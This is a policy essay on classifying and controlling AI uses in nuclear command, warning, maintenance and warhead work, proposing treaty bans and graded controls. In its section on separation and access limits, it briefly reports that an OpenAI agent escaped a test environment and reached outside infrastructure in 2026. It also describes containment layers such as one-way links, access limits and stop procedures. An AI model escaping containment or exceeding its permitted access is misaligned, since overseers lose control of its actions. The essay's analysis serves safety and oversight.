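Cyber defence is the hardest communications use to classify. The digital networks now replacing analogue equipment give intruders more openings, and an intrusion can spread faster than people can respond. Hays reports that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing autonomous agents to defend critical military networks. If a treaty required human approval for every defensive step, it might leave nuclear communications more exposed.

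A defensive tool can disconnect a node, which could be a computer, a relay or a whole command post, within a second of detecting strange traffic from it. If an intruder has taken over the node, this may stop a false message or protect the rest of the network, but a false alarm may cut off the people who need to send or receive an order.

An intrusion-detection model may be most likely to make mistakes in a crisis, because it learned what normal traffic looks like from peacetime data. It could mistake unfamiliar messages, sudden surges in traffic or damaged equipment for an intrusion.

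As with warning sensors, using the same tool on every route removes much of the protection that spare routes provide. If four routes each have their own tool, each tool has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly cutting its route during a crisis, and the errors are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If all four routes use the same model and a tenth of its errors cut all four, the chance is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

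People who lose contact may not know that their own software caused the failure. They could blame the silence on an enemy attack, and in a system like Perimeter it would count towards the conditions for retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. A false report of a cyberattack could therefore affect a nuclear decision even if every message got through.

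### Attacks on the other side's command system

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed rules for AI-enabled cyberattacks in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both were participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts.

Sisson wants the United States and China to give only humans the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country it attacked might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

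Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. He proposes a military hotline for AI incidents because he fears that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity in a way the other mistakes for an attack.

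Both proposals would still allow a person to order an attack on nuclear command systems. Requiring a person to authorize the attack also gives little protection if the software then spreads further than that person intended. A complete ban on cyberattacks against NC3 would be safer, but it would rule out some "left of launch" operations. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

A hotline might help a government explain that its software had malfunctioned, but only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the existing US-China military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She thinks Beijing may need days to agree on a response. The incident channel announced after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 could face the same problem.

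If drafters extended the four-question test to a rival's command and warning systems, the test would prohibit an autonomous attack on them, because the attacker cannot reliably check what its software is doing inside the rival's network or undo the rival's reaction.

### Routing, alerts, isolation and validation

AI that routes message traffic reaches a nuclear function, and a lost order could change the outcome. The use is ancillary if the same message also travels on fixed routes that the software cannot change and operators can switch the software off and resend. The fixed routes are needed because a submarine crew may be unable to confirm receipt without revealing its position, so operators may not know they need to resend. The use is prohibited if the order travels only where the AI sends it, because an error might not be discovered in time.

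An intrusion-detection tool is ancillary when its alerts go to analysts who have the authority to withdraw them and can examine the original network records before anyone treats an intrusion as an attack. The same tool would be prohibited if it sent an unexamined "cyberattack" warning to leaders who had only minutes to respond, or if it raised the alert level of nuclear forces by itself.

Automatic node isolation needs tighter limits. It can be ancillary on an office network, or on one of several command routes, if operators have another way to contact the node and can reconnect it before the break affects an order. The software must also have no control over the remaining routes. A tool that can cut the last working link is prohibited, even if its decisions are usually correct. Some commanders will object, reasonably, that an intruder could use the protected link. They would need to defend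 it with fixed rules and human operators, and accept a slower response.

Using an AI verdict in place of the codes to validate an order is prohibited, because the crew would have no independent check and could not undo a launch. An AI that only flags something odd about an order could be ancillary if the crew can still settle the matter with their codes and by contacting a command post. It must not be able to block the order, even though some supporters of disarmament might welcome a system that wrongly stopped a launch, because the blocked message could be one telling a bomber crew to turn back.

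## Readiness, maintenance and logistics

Crews can carry out a launch order only if they have a working missile, aircraft or submarine. Readiness, which US doctrine places under force management, covers which weapons and crews could act, how soon, and what spare parts they have. It includes the alert level, which sets how quickly a force must be able to launch. The United States keeps most of its land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes, but took its bombers off round-the-clock alert in 1991.

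Much of this is ordinary supply work. *Global Strike's North Star Readiness Campaign bolsters operational readiness* (Sedlak, 2026) describes a US Air Force effort to get more B-52 and B-1 bombers flying. Staff meet every day to trace late parts, and some deliveries that took a week or more now take two or three days. The number of parts problems serious enough to affect missions has fallen from more than 450 to about 160. Sedlak does not mention AI, but AI is well suited to forecasting which parts will run short.

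### From a sensor reading to a repair order

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part shortly before it is likely to fail. Biagini's *B-1 CBM+ Goes Live!* describes how the Air Force introduced it on the B-1. Sensors on each aircraft record fault codes and other data, and software turns these into alerts about particular parts. Staff judge whether an alert is justified, then decide when and where to do the work. In the first week they acted on alerts for four parts at one Texas base.

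A maintenance alert is based on an estimated probability of failure, which a model can learn from the readings of earlier parts that failed. Suppose the model estimates that a pump has an 8 per cent chance of failing in the next 100 flying hours. If a failure would ground the aircraft for 20 days, waiting would lose 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 days on average. A planned replacement takes one day, so engineers should replace the pump. If the true chance was only 2 per cent, waiting would have lost just 0.4 days on average, and the engineers have spent a day replacing a pump that was probably still good.

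Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, uses predictive maintenance as his example of a low-stakes nuclear use. He lists six conditions that make a use less risky, and maintenance usually meets them. Mistakes have minor consequences, commercial firms do similar work, and people have time to review the output. They can also check it against the equipment, for example by taking apart a replaced pump and measuring the wear. Maintenance can continue if the software fails, and a mechanic can correct a bad repair order.

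Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs American bombers and land-based missiles, has worked with the company Virtualitics on predictive maintenance since at least 2022, according to *AI to support Air Force Global Strike Command with predictive maintenance* (Mesch, 2022). In July 2024, several companies also gave the command a demonstration of drones and AI software for inspecting B-52s, according to *307th Bomb Wing jets get innovative treatment* (Daigle, 2024).

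Whether software counts as nuclear can depend on the aircraft it is used for. A parts forecast for a nuclear-armed B-52 supports a nuclear function, but one for a B-1 does not, because the United States gave up that aircraft's nuclear role in the 1990s. AIwire's *Air Force Looks to AI to Help Maintain Bombers, ICBMs* (2022) includes the B-1 among the command's nuclear-capable bombers, but Sedlak calls it a conventional option.

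### Forty bombers and five mistakes

Suppose an air force has 40 nuclear bombers, of which ten are in the workshop and 30 can fly. One morning a new version of the forecasting model wrongly marks five of the 30 as unavailable. Two inspection teams work separately, each taking four hours per aircraft, so they can clear all five in 12 hours. In peacetime the air force cancels a few training flights and lists the bombers as available again the next day.

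In a crisis, a leader may have only four hours to decide whether to wait or to use his bombers before an enemy destroys them. Suppose he wants at least 12 bombers to survive an attack, and his planners expect the attack to destroy 60 per cent of those available.

| | True position | Model's first report | After four hours of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers listed as available | 30 | 25 | 27 |
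| Expected to survive an attack | 12 | 10 | About 11 |

If readiness figures falsely show a shortage of usable weapons, a leader who could safely wait may think he can't. McDonnell and colleagues call this pressure to launch the "use-them-or-lose-them" dilemma and suggest that AI could ease it by helping forces survive an attack. A false shortage would make it worse. Even if the leader doesn't launch, he might load weapons on other aircraft to make up the shortfall, and the enemy might see this.

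Human inspectors rarely make the same mistake on five aircraft in one morning, but one bad update to a shared model can cause it to list five working bombers as broken. Listing five broken bombers as ready is also dangerous, because a leader may take a risk he would have avoided had he known the true number.

General Cotton of Strategic Command said in 2024 that AI could save time in working out "what's the status of my forces", according to TWZ. That is a sensible use, but it could pass a maintenance model's mistake from a workshop to a commander. A simple safeguard would be to report the bombers separately as 25 ready, five flagged but not inspected, and ten in the workshop, so that the leader would know the shortage might not be real.

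### How a rival reads a repair schedule

Governments use readiness to send messages. In Sedlak's article, the head of Global Strike Command says that better parts and support for the bombers send "a clear message to our adversaries and allies alike". Rivals also look for signs of readiness that governments don't intend as messages. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence told its officers abroad to watch for preparations for a nuclear attack, including ordinary signs like blood drives and lights on late in ministries.

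An automatic schedule could create such a sign by accident. Suppose a country normally has three of its eight missile submarines at sea. Its software predicts a shortage of dockyard workers next month and moves two departures earlier, which puts five submarines at sea. The change makes sense given the shortage, but a rival in the middle of a crisis may think the country is moving its weapons to safety before a strike.

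The rival may be using AI to watch for such departures. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could monitor unusual vehicle movements around nuclear sites and abnormal concentrations or dispersal of key personnel and equipment. One side's scheduling software and the other's monitoring software could together produce a false warning even if both worked correctly. A planner who has to approve each schedule change could delay the departures, but only if someone has told him about the crisis and asked him to consider how the movement will look to the rival.

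Even when maintenance software works, its effect on nuclear risk is uncertain. McDonnell and colleagues expect better maintenance to make more weapons available and reduce the chance that a mission fails, but they could not say whether it would make leaders more or less likely to escalate. A government with more working bombers might feel safer and wait, or it might feel strong enough to threaten.

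### Crews, technicians and guards

Personnel software raises similar problems on a smaller scale. Lisa Daigle (2022), reporting Virtualitics' announcement, writes that the company's algorithm matches technicians to the right jobs. A supervisor will usually notice if the algorithm sends an engine specialist to repair a radio. An error would matter much more if the algorithm assigned missile crews and left a launch centre without a qualified pair.

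The United States also continuously checks the reliability of people with access to nuclear weapons, including for debt, drug misuse and mental health problems. Lin suggests that AI could flag cases for people to review. But a model trained on peacetime data might mistake the stress of a crisis for unreliability. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 per cent of 2,000 people, or 20, in a normal month. If that rate rose to 10 per cent in a crisis, it would wrongly flag 200. If each flag automatically suspended someone, a commander could lose a tenth of his staff when he most needs them. Requiring a reviewer to confirm each flag before anyone is suspended would avoid this.

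In training, AI could generate scenarios, play the enemy and grade a crew's responses. Apart from a simulation reaching live equipment, as in 1979, the main danger is that crews learn the wrong habits. Nearly every alarm outside training has been false, so crews may come to trust alarms too much if nearly every alarm in the simulator turns out to be an attack. Instructors have months to notice this and add more false alarms.

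For physical security, McDonnell and colleagues list biometric entry checks, software that detects unusual patterns around storage sites, autonomous patrol units and tools for detecting insider threats. Such tools might keep a thief away from a warhead, but they might also lock out an authorised crew. Guards therefore need another way to identify people and open the door.

A security alarm can affect alert levels. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin a wiring fault set off the wrong signal and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. If AI cameras had raised the first alarm, people would still have needed to check it before another base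 acted.

### AI in the warhead laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, looks after American warheads. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) describes this work as maintaining, refurbishing and acquiring weapons, and funding the science needed to certify the stockpile. Since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, its laboratories have relied heavily on simulations and smaller experiments to judge whether old warheads would still work.

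Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that it was running OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Planned uses of the model included studying how plutonium ages. The acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) said the agency was using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data and improve experiment design. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by October the agency was also using AI in its programme to modernise warheads.

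The work grew under the Genesis Mission, a White House programme that connects the laboratories' supercomputers with AI. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of the programme's first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. One would use AI to search old test results, some in handwritten notes or on film. Others would automate parts of experiments and speed up the handover from warhead designers to factories.

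The first product was Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) says that AI and 3D printing made it 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, though the announcement gives no costs for either method. Scientists dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful tests in May 2026. Rob Leland, Sandia National Laboratories' new chief AI officer, wants to move the capability into an official weapons programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sandia Names Rob Leland Chief AI Officer*.

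It is doubtful that any of this belongs in a treaty about nuclear decisions. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA administrator Williams (2026) separates designing and building warheads from decisions to use them, which he says belong to the president alone. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design, safety and security, though he worries about its use in most other parts of the nuclear enterprise.

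But Williams also wants new weapons soon enough to "influence adversary decision-making", and in a May 2026 speech described a "relatively narrow window" for designing, testing and certifying them in time (Williams, 2026). A critic could fairly reply that the work is meant to affect nuclear decisions. McDonnell and colleagues add that AI models of weapons effects might let planners use smaller explosions with little fallout, which could make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

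These objections are to the weapons themselves, and they would apply even if engineers had designed the weapons without AI. The four-question test is meant to identify errors that people can't catch or reverse, and a design team has years to find its mistakes. The treaty should therefore exclude warhead design, and states that want to limit new warheads should negotiate those limits directly.

Certification is closer to the boundary because it affects which weapons a leader believes he can rely on. The laboratory directors report to the president every year on the condition of the stockpile and whether they need an explosive test to resolve a problem. If a model wrongly showed that plutonium was ageing badly, the error could contribute to a decision to resume testing, and other countries might follow. Scientists would have months to check the result against physical samples, so the use is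 ancillary. It would be prohibited if, during a crisis, staff sent a leader an unchecked result showing that a whole class of warheads had failed.

### Exempting logistics or including it

Treaty drafters have good practical reasons to exempt all logistics. AI has clear benefits in this area, most errors waste only time and money, and a treaty that covered every spare-parts program would give inspectors more paperwork than they could handle. Governments would also resist opening their supply systems to rivals, since a list of missing parts shows which weapons don't work.

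Shanahan's warning about cascading error supports the opposite conclusion. He gives no example from maintenance, but the case of the 40 bombers shows how errors there might cascade. A wrong estimate about a part could lead to a wrong count of aircraft, which could then become a reason to launch early.

A complete exemption would also be easy to abuse, because a state could describe software that moves missiles out of their garages as a logistics tool. It is better to include readiness in the treaty, provided that drafters dismiss harmless uses quickly. A program that only buys pumps for a warehouse has no realistic way to change an alert level or an order, so it fails question 2. The treaty could reasonably place light controls on it or none.

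### Parts forecasts, training and alert levels under the test

A parts forecast for a nuclear bomber is ancillary when mechanics can inspect the aircraft before anyone relies on the forecast and commanders can return the aircraft to service. The use is prohibited if the forecast automatically removes aircraft from the total a leader sees in a crisis and nobody has time to inspect them. The state could keep using the forecast if it reported flagged aircraft separately and let a commander decide whether to ground them.

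AI used for crew training is ancillary if the simulator has no connection to live systems and instructors review what it teaches. An AI grade that instantly removed a crew from duty would need closer scrutiny, because an error could leave weapons without people to operate them. In peacetime, an instructor can overrule the grade and return the crew to duty. During a crisis, the software should not be able to remove anyone by itself.

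Software that changes alert levels automatically is prohibited. It acts directly on a nuclear function, so an error changes the alert level itself. Officers can then stand the forces down, but they can't undo a rival's reaction. The ban should also cover software that lowers the alert level automatically, because leaders who suddenly find their forces unready may rush to restore readiness. Software that only suggests a change could be ancillary if officers check its reasons against separate evidence and the old alert level stays in force until they decide.

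## Controls on uses outside the ban

Many of the tools examined so far are ancillary, usually because people could catch and reverse an error. They could become dangerous if fewer staff check them, or if those staff lose access to the original data or learn to trust the machine. A treaty therefore needs controls to keep those checks working. The levels and controls below are illustrations, and no state has adopted them as a set.

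### Matching the burden to the risk

Every control costs staff time and money, so its burden should rise with the risk that remains after existing checks:

remaining risk = chance of an error × chance that the checks miss it × harm if they do

Suppose a parts-forecasting program makes 20 errors a year, mechanics miss half of them, and each missed error grounds a bomber for a day, so the air force loses ten bomber-days a year. A second inspector who caught half of the missed errors would save five of those days, which few air forces would think worth a full year's salary. A program that translates intercepted orders might make only one serious error in ten years, but if that error could help to trigger a nuclear alert, a second linguist would be worth the salary. Nobody can put a convincing figure on the harm of nuclear war, so the formula can't rank every use, but it can still help identify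 which of the three factors a control would reduce.

A control should also address the way the harm would arise. Encryption can stop an intruder from altering a translation, but it doesn't correct a mistranslated verb. A linguist would catch that error but might not notice that an intruder had replaced the recording.

Civilian nuclear safety has long worked on this principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls it a graded approach, in which the strictness of a control should match the likelihood and consequences of losing control. The agency sorts radioactive sources into five categories by comparing each source's activity with the amount that could severely injure someone. Sources with at least 1,000 times that amount, such as those in large cancer-treatment machines, are in the strictest category, and those with less than a hundredth of it are in the lightest.

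Inspectors have no instrument for measuring a language model's influence over a general, as they do for radioactivity. States would therefore have to grade AI uses by judgement, and they would have a motive to grade their own leniently.

### Three levels of control

Some ancillary uses need no control. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of a word processor that suggests how to finish a sentence in an officer's routine paper about nuclear forces.

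The lightest level, **record only**, suits uses whose errors could not realistically change a nuclear judgement, alert level, target or order. The state records what the tool does, which version is in use, who runs it and who receives the output. The Pentagon already requires similar records from teams that use AI to write software. Under rules in force since 8 September 2026, they must list the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

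The **test and separate** control suits uses where an error could change an outcome but people have weeks or months to find it. The state tests the tool before use and keeps it separate from live nuclear systems, so that work can continue if the tool fails.

**Approve, monitor and report** is for uses closer to the ban, either because people have only hours or days to catch an error or because the use depends on a safeguard that could lapse. A named senior official approves the use in writing for a fixed period. Staff then monitor it and report serious errors. Each level includes the controls of the lighter levels, where they apply.

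The table gives eight examples. A review trigger is a change that should make the state classify the use again.

| Use | Level | Main controls | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering pumps for a warehouse | Record only | Entry in a register | Staff start using its data to count available aircraft |
| Matching technicians to routine repairs | Record only | Entry in a register | It starts assigning missile crews |
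| Reviewing past warning alarms | Test and separate | One-way copy of the data; engineers check findings against recordings | It can change live thresholds |
| Generating attacks for crew training | Test and separate | Separate network; "exercise" label on every screen | Anyone connects the simulator to live equipment |
| Estimating blast damage in peacetime | Test and separate | A second method with different assumptions | Planning time falls from months to hours |
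| Translating intercepted orders | Approve, monitor and report | A linguist hears the original; label on the translation | A shift has no linguist |
| Searching satellite images for launchers | Approve, monitor and report | People view every image of known bases | Analysts no longer have time to view them |
| Routing command messages | Approve, monitor and report | Copies on fixed routes; an off switch | A fixed route closes |

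Most of these triggers can occur without any change to the code. A new software version should also prompt a review, but a state may not notice the change if the supplier updates its model remotely. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addresses this for American forces. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

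### Labels and independent human assessment

Labelling AI-made content tells readers where a claim came from, so that they don't mistake one model's output for several human reports. But labels can disappear when people copy text, and if 95 per cent of briefings say "prepared with AI", a busy officer will stop reading the label. A useful label would mark the particular claims that came from a model and link each one to the original image or recording.

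The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited American agencies from issuing reports that rested solely on AI output unless the reports carried a clear enough warning. This rule was formally in force when the false report on the Chinese cargo ship circulated in spring 2026, but the report reached commanders looking like any other, and the people preparing to board the ship saw no warning. The analyst may have broken the rule, or the rule may not have applied, since a report that also draws on human intelligence doesn't rest "solely" on AI.

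An independent human assessment does more than a label because someone has to form a view from the original evidence. It guards against automation bias only if the assessor forms that view before seeing the machine's answer. It can also become a formality, which supervisors could detect by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many the assessors catch.

This is also the most expensive control, because the state must keep many of the experts the software might have replaced. A government that bought the software to save on their salaries will be tempted to drop the control.

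### Separation and limits on access

A one-way data link, often called a data diode, commonly has a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. If the link runs from the live warning system to an AI tool, the tool can study a copy of live warning data without being able to alter the system. A link running the other way would protect the tool but expose the warning crew to its output.

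The receiver on a one-way link can't send an acknowledgement, so lost data may go unnoticed. People can also carry information around the link. In 1979 a technician loaded the NORAD training tape by hand, which a data diode would not have prevented.

Separate networks make it harder for an intruder or a faulty program to move from an office computer to a command post. But they still need updates and files from outside, which someone has to bring in. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, reached Iranian centrifuge equipment that was not connected to the internet, probably on a USB drive. A separate network also doesn't prevent errors by a model that staff have deliberately installed on it, such as misreading a report. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

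Limits on tool access restrict what an AI system can open, change, run or send. A program that summarises reports needs permission to read them, but it doesn't need an email account. With tight limits, a mistake affects only the system's written output until a person acts on it. Limits fail when administrators grant broad permissions for convenience, or when two permissions that are harmless separately become risky together. For example, an agent that may write and run code could build a tool that its designers never gave it.

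In 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of a test environment and reached outside infrastructure, which is a reason to use several layers of control. A state could withhold passwords, block outgoing traffic, use a one-way link and have a person watch for unusual activity, so that one mistake would not be enough to let an AI system reach other systems. The layers should also have different administrators, because someone could otherwise use one stolen account to switch them all off.

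### Crisis tests, fallbacks, stops and notices

A test under crisis conditions should include missing data, contradictory reports, deliberate deception and staff at the end of a long shift. It can reveal faults that a calm test misses, such as a model that gives far more aggressive advice under a deadline. But the people taking part know they are safe, and the designers can include only the surprises they think of. The results also stop being valid when the model, the staff or the time available changes.

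A non-AI fallback, such as printed tables, an older program or a team that can plot a route by hand, lets people keep working when the software fails or they stop trusting it. Saltini concludes that AI is most beneficial in narrow functions that have redundancy and oversight by design, and a fallback provides the redundancy. But a planned fallback may not work in practice. If software lets twenty people do work that once needed two thousand, those twenty cannot do it all with the software switched off. The state should therefore run some unannounced drills with the AI turned off to see how much of the work gets done.

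A stop procedure sets out who may switch a tool off, how they do it and what happens next. The person on duty should be able to use it without asking permission. What happens after the tool is switched off needs the most thought, because a sudden stop can do damage, for example by cutting the route a message was about to take. A good procedure leaves the older arrangement in place, whether that is the previous target list, the fixed routes or the existing alert level.

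Another useful control is to confirm that an AI agent has been contained before it resumes work. Three US agencies recommended this to AI developers in 2026, in voluntary guidance on training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On a military network, the government itself would also have to control the shutdown switch, since the White House memorandum seeks to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. That protects commanders from a supplier who withdraws a tool during a war, but it also means that a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault can only warn the government and rely on it to act.

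A duty to report incidents stops an error from repeating elsewhere. If three offices use the same translation model and one finds that it confuses drills with real orders, the other two need to know within hours. People may stay silent to avoid blame or protect a secret, so the duty should cover near misses, and nobody who reports one promptly should be punished. A government could also tell a rival about an error whose effects the rival might have seen, such as an unplanned submarine departure, but would be reluctant to if the explanation revealed a weakness.

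### The American framework and its repeal

The 2024 White House framework is the closest model for a system with both bans and graded controls. It sorted uses of AI in American national security systems into prohibited, high-impact and other uses, with a separate category for decisions about federal staff.

Under one prohibition, agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The reference to intent leaves a large gap. If a warning crew gradually stops checking a model and accepts whatever it shows, the human is no longer in the loop in practice, though nobody intended it.

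A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as a "principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, including to national security. The listed examples included AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis, but not missile warning or nuclear targeting, though the general definition could have covered both. But the definition would probably have missed a tool that supplied one of ten inputs to a decision, even if the other nine came from the same model.

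Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its purpose, data and possible failures, and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency could not use the system if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It also had to test the system in a realistic setting, train its operators, guard against over-reliance and monitor the results. Someone outside the development team had to evaluate the system "to the extent practicable". These duties would fit the two stricter levels well.

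Treaty drafters should be cautious about copying the waivers. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these minimum practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would unacceptably impede critical operations. Almost any nuclear command could claim that during a crisis. The officer had to justify each waiver in writing, report it to the national security adviser within three days and review it every year, and could not waive the prohibitions.

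A newer Department of Homeland Security policy has fewer limits. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including a prohibition. A critic at the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that such a waiver needs no independent privacy or civil rights review and has no expiry date. A nuclear treaty should allow no waiver of its ban, and any waiver of a control should expire automatically, because officials are rarely quick to reimpose a rule they found inconvenient.

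The framework is no longer in force because a Trump administration memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the Biden memorandum behind it, together with "associated guidance". The new memorandum has no nuclear clause. It ordered a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by early September, but no public version seems to have appeared. It also ordered a classified annex, which might contain nuclear rules. The administration's statements still include the American promise to keep a human in the loop, and section 1638 still sets a policy on executing the president's decisions, but agencies no longer have the published procedures that accompanied the promise.

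Observers disagree about the direction of the change because they compare the memorandum with different earlier policies. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* compares it with Biden's policy and stresses that nothing replaces the lists and minimum practices. Klare's (2026) *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* compares it with the Trump administration's 2025 stance and sees more caution, because the memorandum requires rigorous testing and security measures. Both assessments are right, but the important point for a treaty is that one president issued these controls and the next removed them by signing a memorandum.

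### Five principles and fail-safe reviews

Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* offers a looser model, based on five principles. First, humans remain the most important element of nuclear command. Second, states should judge AI together with the rest of their nuclear posture. Third, international limits on AI are unlikely because nobody could verify them. Fourth, each state can reduce the risks of its own AI. Fifth, AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to keep unauthorised people away from weapons.

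The second principle would improve the three levels. A state that has only submarine-based missiles, and can wait out a doubtful warning, has less to fear from a faulty satellite filter than a state that plans to launch on warning. The same filter might therefore need lighter controls in the first state. The second state would see this as unfair, but it could qualify for lighter controls by giving itself more time to decide.

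Under the fourth principle, Lin lists his six conditions for a less risky use, such as time for review and a clear right answer to check against. He says no common scale can combine them, but the more of them a use meets, the more likely it is to make sense. Counting conditions works for comparing two maintenance tools, but it is a poor way to decide what to allow, because a use could meet five conditions and fail the one that matters. A program that ranks responses to an attack does not become safe just because companies sell similar software and staff can easily switch it off. Under the four-question test, by contrast, a lack of time to check an influential output is enough for a ban.

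Lin's third principle is a direct objection to the idea of a treaty. Even if he is right about verification, states could adopt most of the controls without a treaty, since each would benefit from fewer errors in its own forces.

States could also conduct fail-safe reviews, in which specialists examine nuclear weapons, warning sensors and command links as a whole for ways that an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. A commission under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick carried out one for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. The Rome Declaration also calls for such reviews.

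A whole-system review can find problems that tool-by-tool controls miss, such as many small risks that add up or a single model behind half the tools. But the findings stay mostly secret, and a review every few decades can't keep up with software that changes every few months.

### How to show a very low failure rate

A more ambitious proposal is to set a maximum acceptable risk and let each state decide how to meet it. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that the United States and China agree on a limit on the probability of accidental nuclear launch, such as one in 10 million per year. The limit would apply whatever mix of AI, older software and people a state used.

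The idea comes from American regulation of nuclear power. Regulators once mainly prescribed safety features. In the 1970s they began to calculate the probability of different accidents, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large radioactive release less than once in a million years of operation. The regulator illustrates its approach with a rule for skydivers that requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but doesn't specify whether a cord or an automatic device opens it.

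Analysts would estimate the risk of a launch with an event tree, which starts with a failure and multiplies the chances that each safeguard also fails. In an invented example, an AI system falsely reports a missile attack once a year. Other systems fail to correct the report one time in 100, operators then miss the error one time in 100, and a leader who receives the report orders a launch one time in 1,000. The risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 10 million per year, which equals the suggested limit.

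Now suppose the other systems tend to fail on the same unusual data that makes the report look convincing to operators, so that operators miss half of the reports that reach them. The risk rises to 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001, or one in 200,000, which is fifty times the limit. The result depends mostly on how often operators miss such reports in a crisis, and nobody has good data on that. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques are weak on human and organisational factors, and want states to keep layered safeguards as well.

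Testing could supply some of the numbers, but it runs into a statistical limit. If a tool fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the tool fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. To claim that it fails less than once in 10 million uses, they would need about 30 million trials with no failures.

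Those trials would also have to be independent and resemble real use. If engineers replay 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the tool nearly always gives the same answer to the same scenario, they have closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound is about one in ten.

History doesn't help much either. The nuclear-armed states have together controlled their weapons for roughly 500 years, counting each state's years separately, with no known accidental launch. Even if we generously treat each of those years as an independent trial, the record supports only an upper bound on the risk of about 3 ÷ 500, or one in 170 per state per year, which is far above one in 10 million.

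Engineers need fewer trials if they test each layer of safeguards separately. If two safeguards each fail less than once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both should fail together less than about once in a million uses. Showing this takes about 6,000 trials instead of three million. But the safeguards, like paired warning sensors, may not fail independently, and confirming that they do by direct testing would again take about three million trials.

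Reactor accidents are another reason for caution. One reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima released large amounts of radioactive material, which is about one reactor for every 5,000 of the roughly 20,000 reactor-years that power reactors have run worldwide. These accidents don't refute the American benchmark, which covered American reactors, but they suggest that a very small calculated risk can leave out the causes of real accidents, such as a badly run test or a tsunami that flooded the backup generators.

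A threshold is much more useful for ruling tools out than for approving them. A tool that failed only once in a million uses would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing during 3,000 trials, so even one failure is strong evidence that the true rate is higher. Event trees also show which safeguard most needs more funding. States should use thresholds and event trees for these purposes, but should not accept a calculated figure as proof that a use is safe. Saltini and Pan accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find it too high even at its lowest achievable level. They think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

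### Do controls lend legitimacy to nuclear AI?

Supporters of disarmament may object to a treaty that lists permitted uses, even under controls, because a government can then present its nuclear AI as internationally approved. Military staff may see it that way too. The West Point cadets were more willing to follow advice from a source labeled "tested", and official approval might similarly make a commander less careful.

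Even without a treaty, companies are already putting general-purpose models on classified networks, which weakens the objection. Outsiders do not know which of those models staff use in nuclear work. Without controls, the same tools would probably spread with fewer records and less testing.

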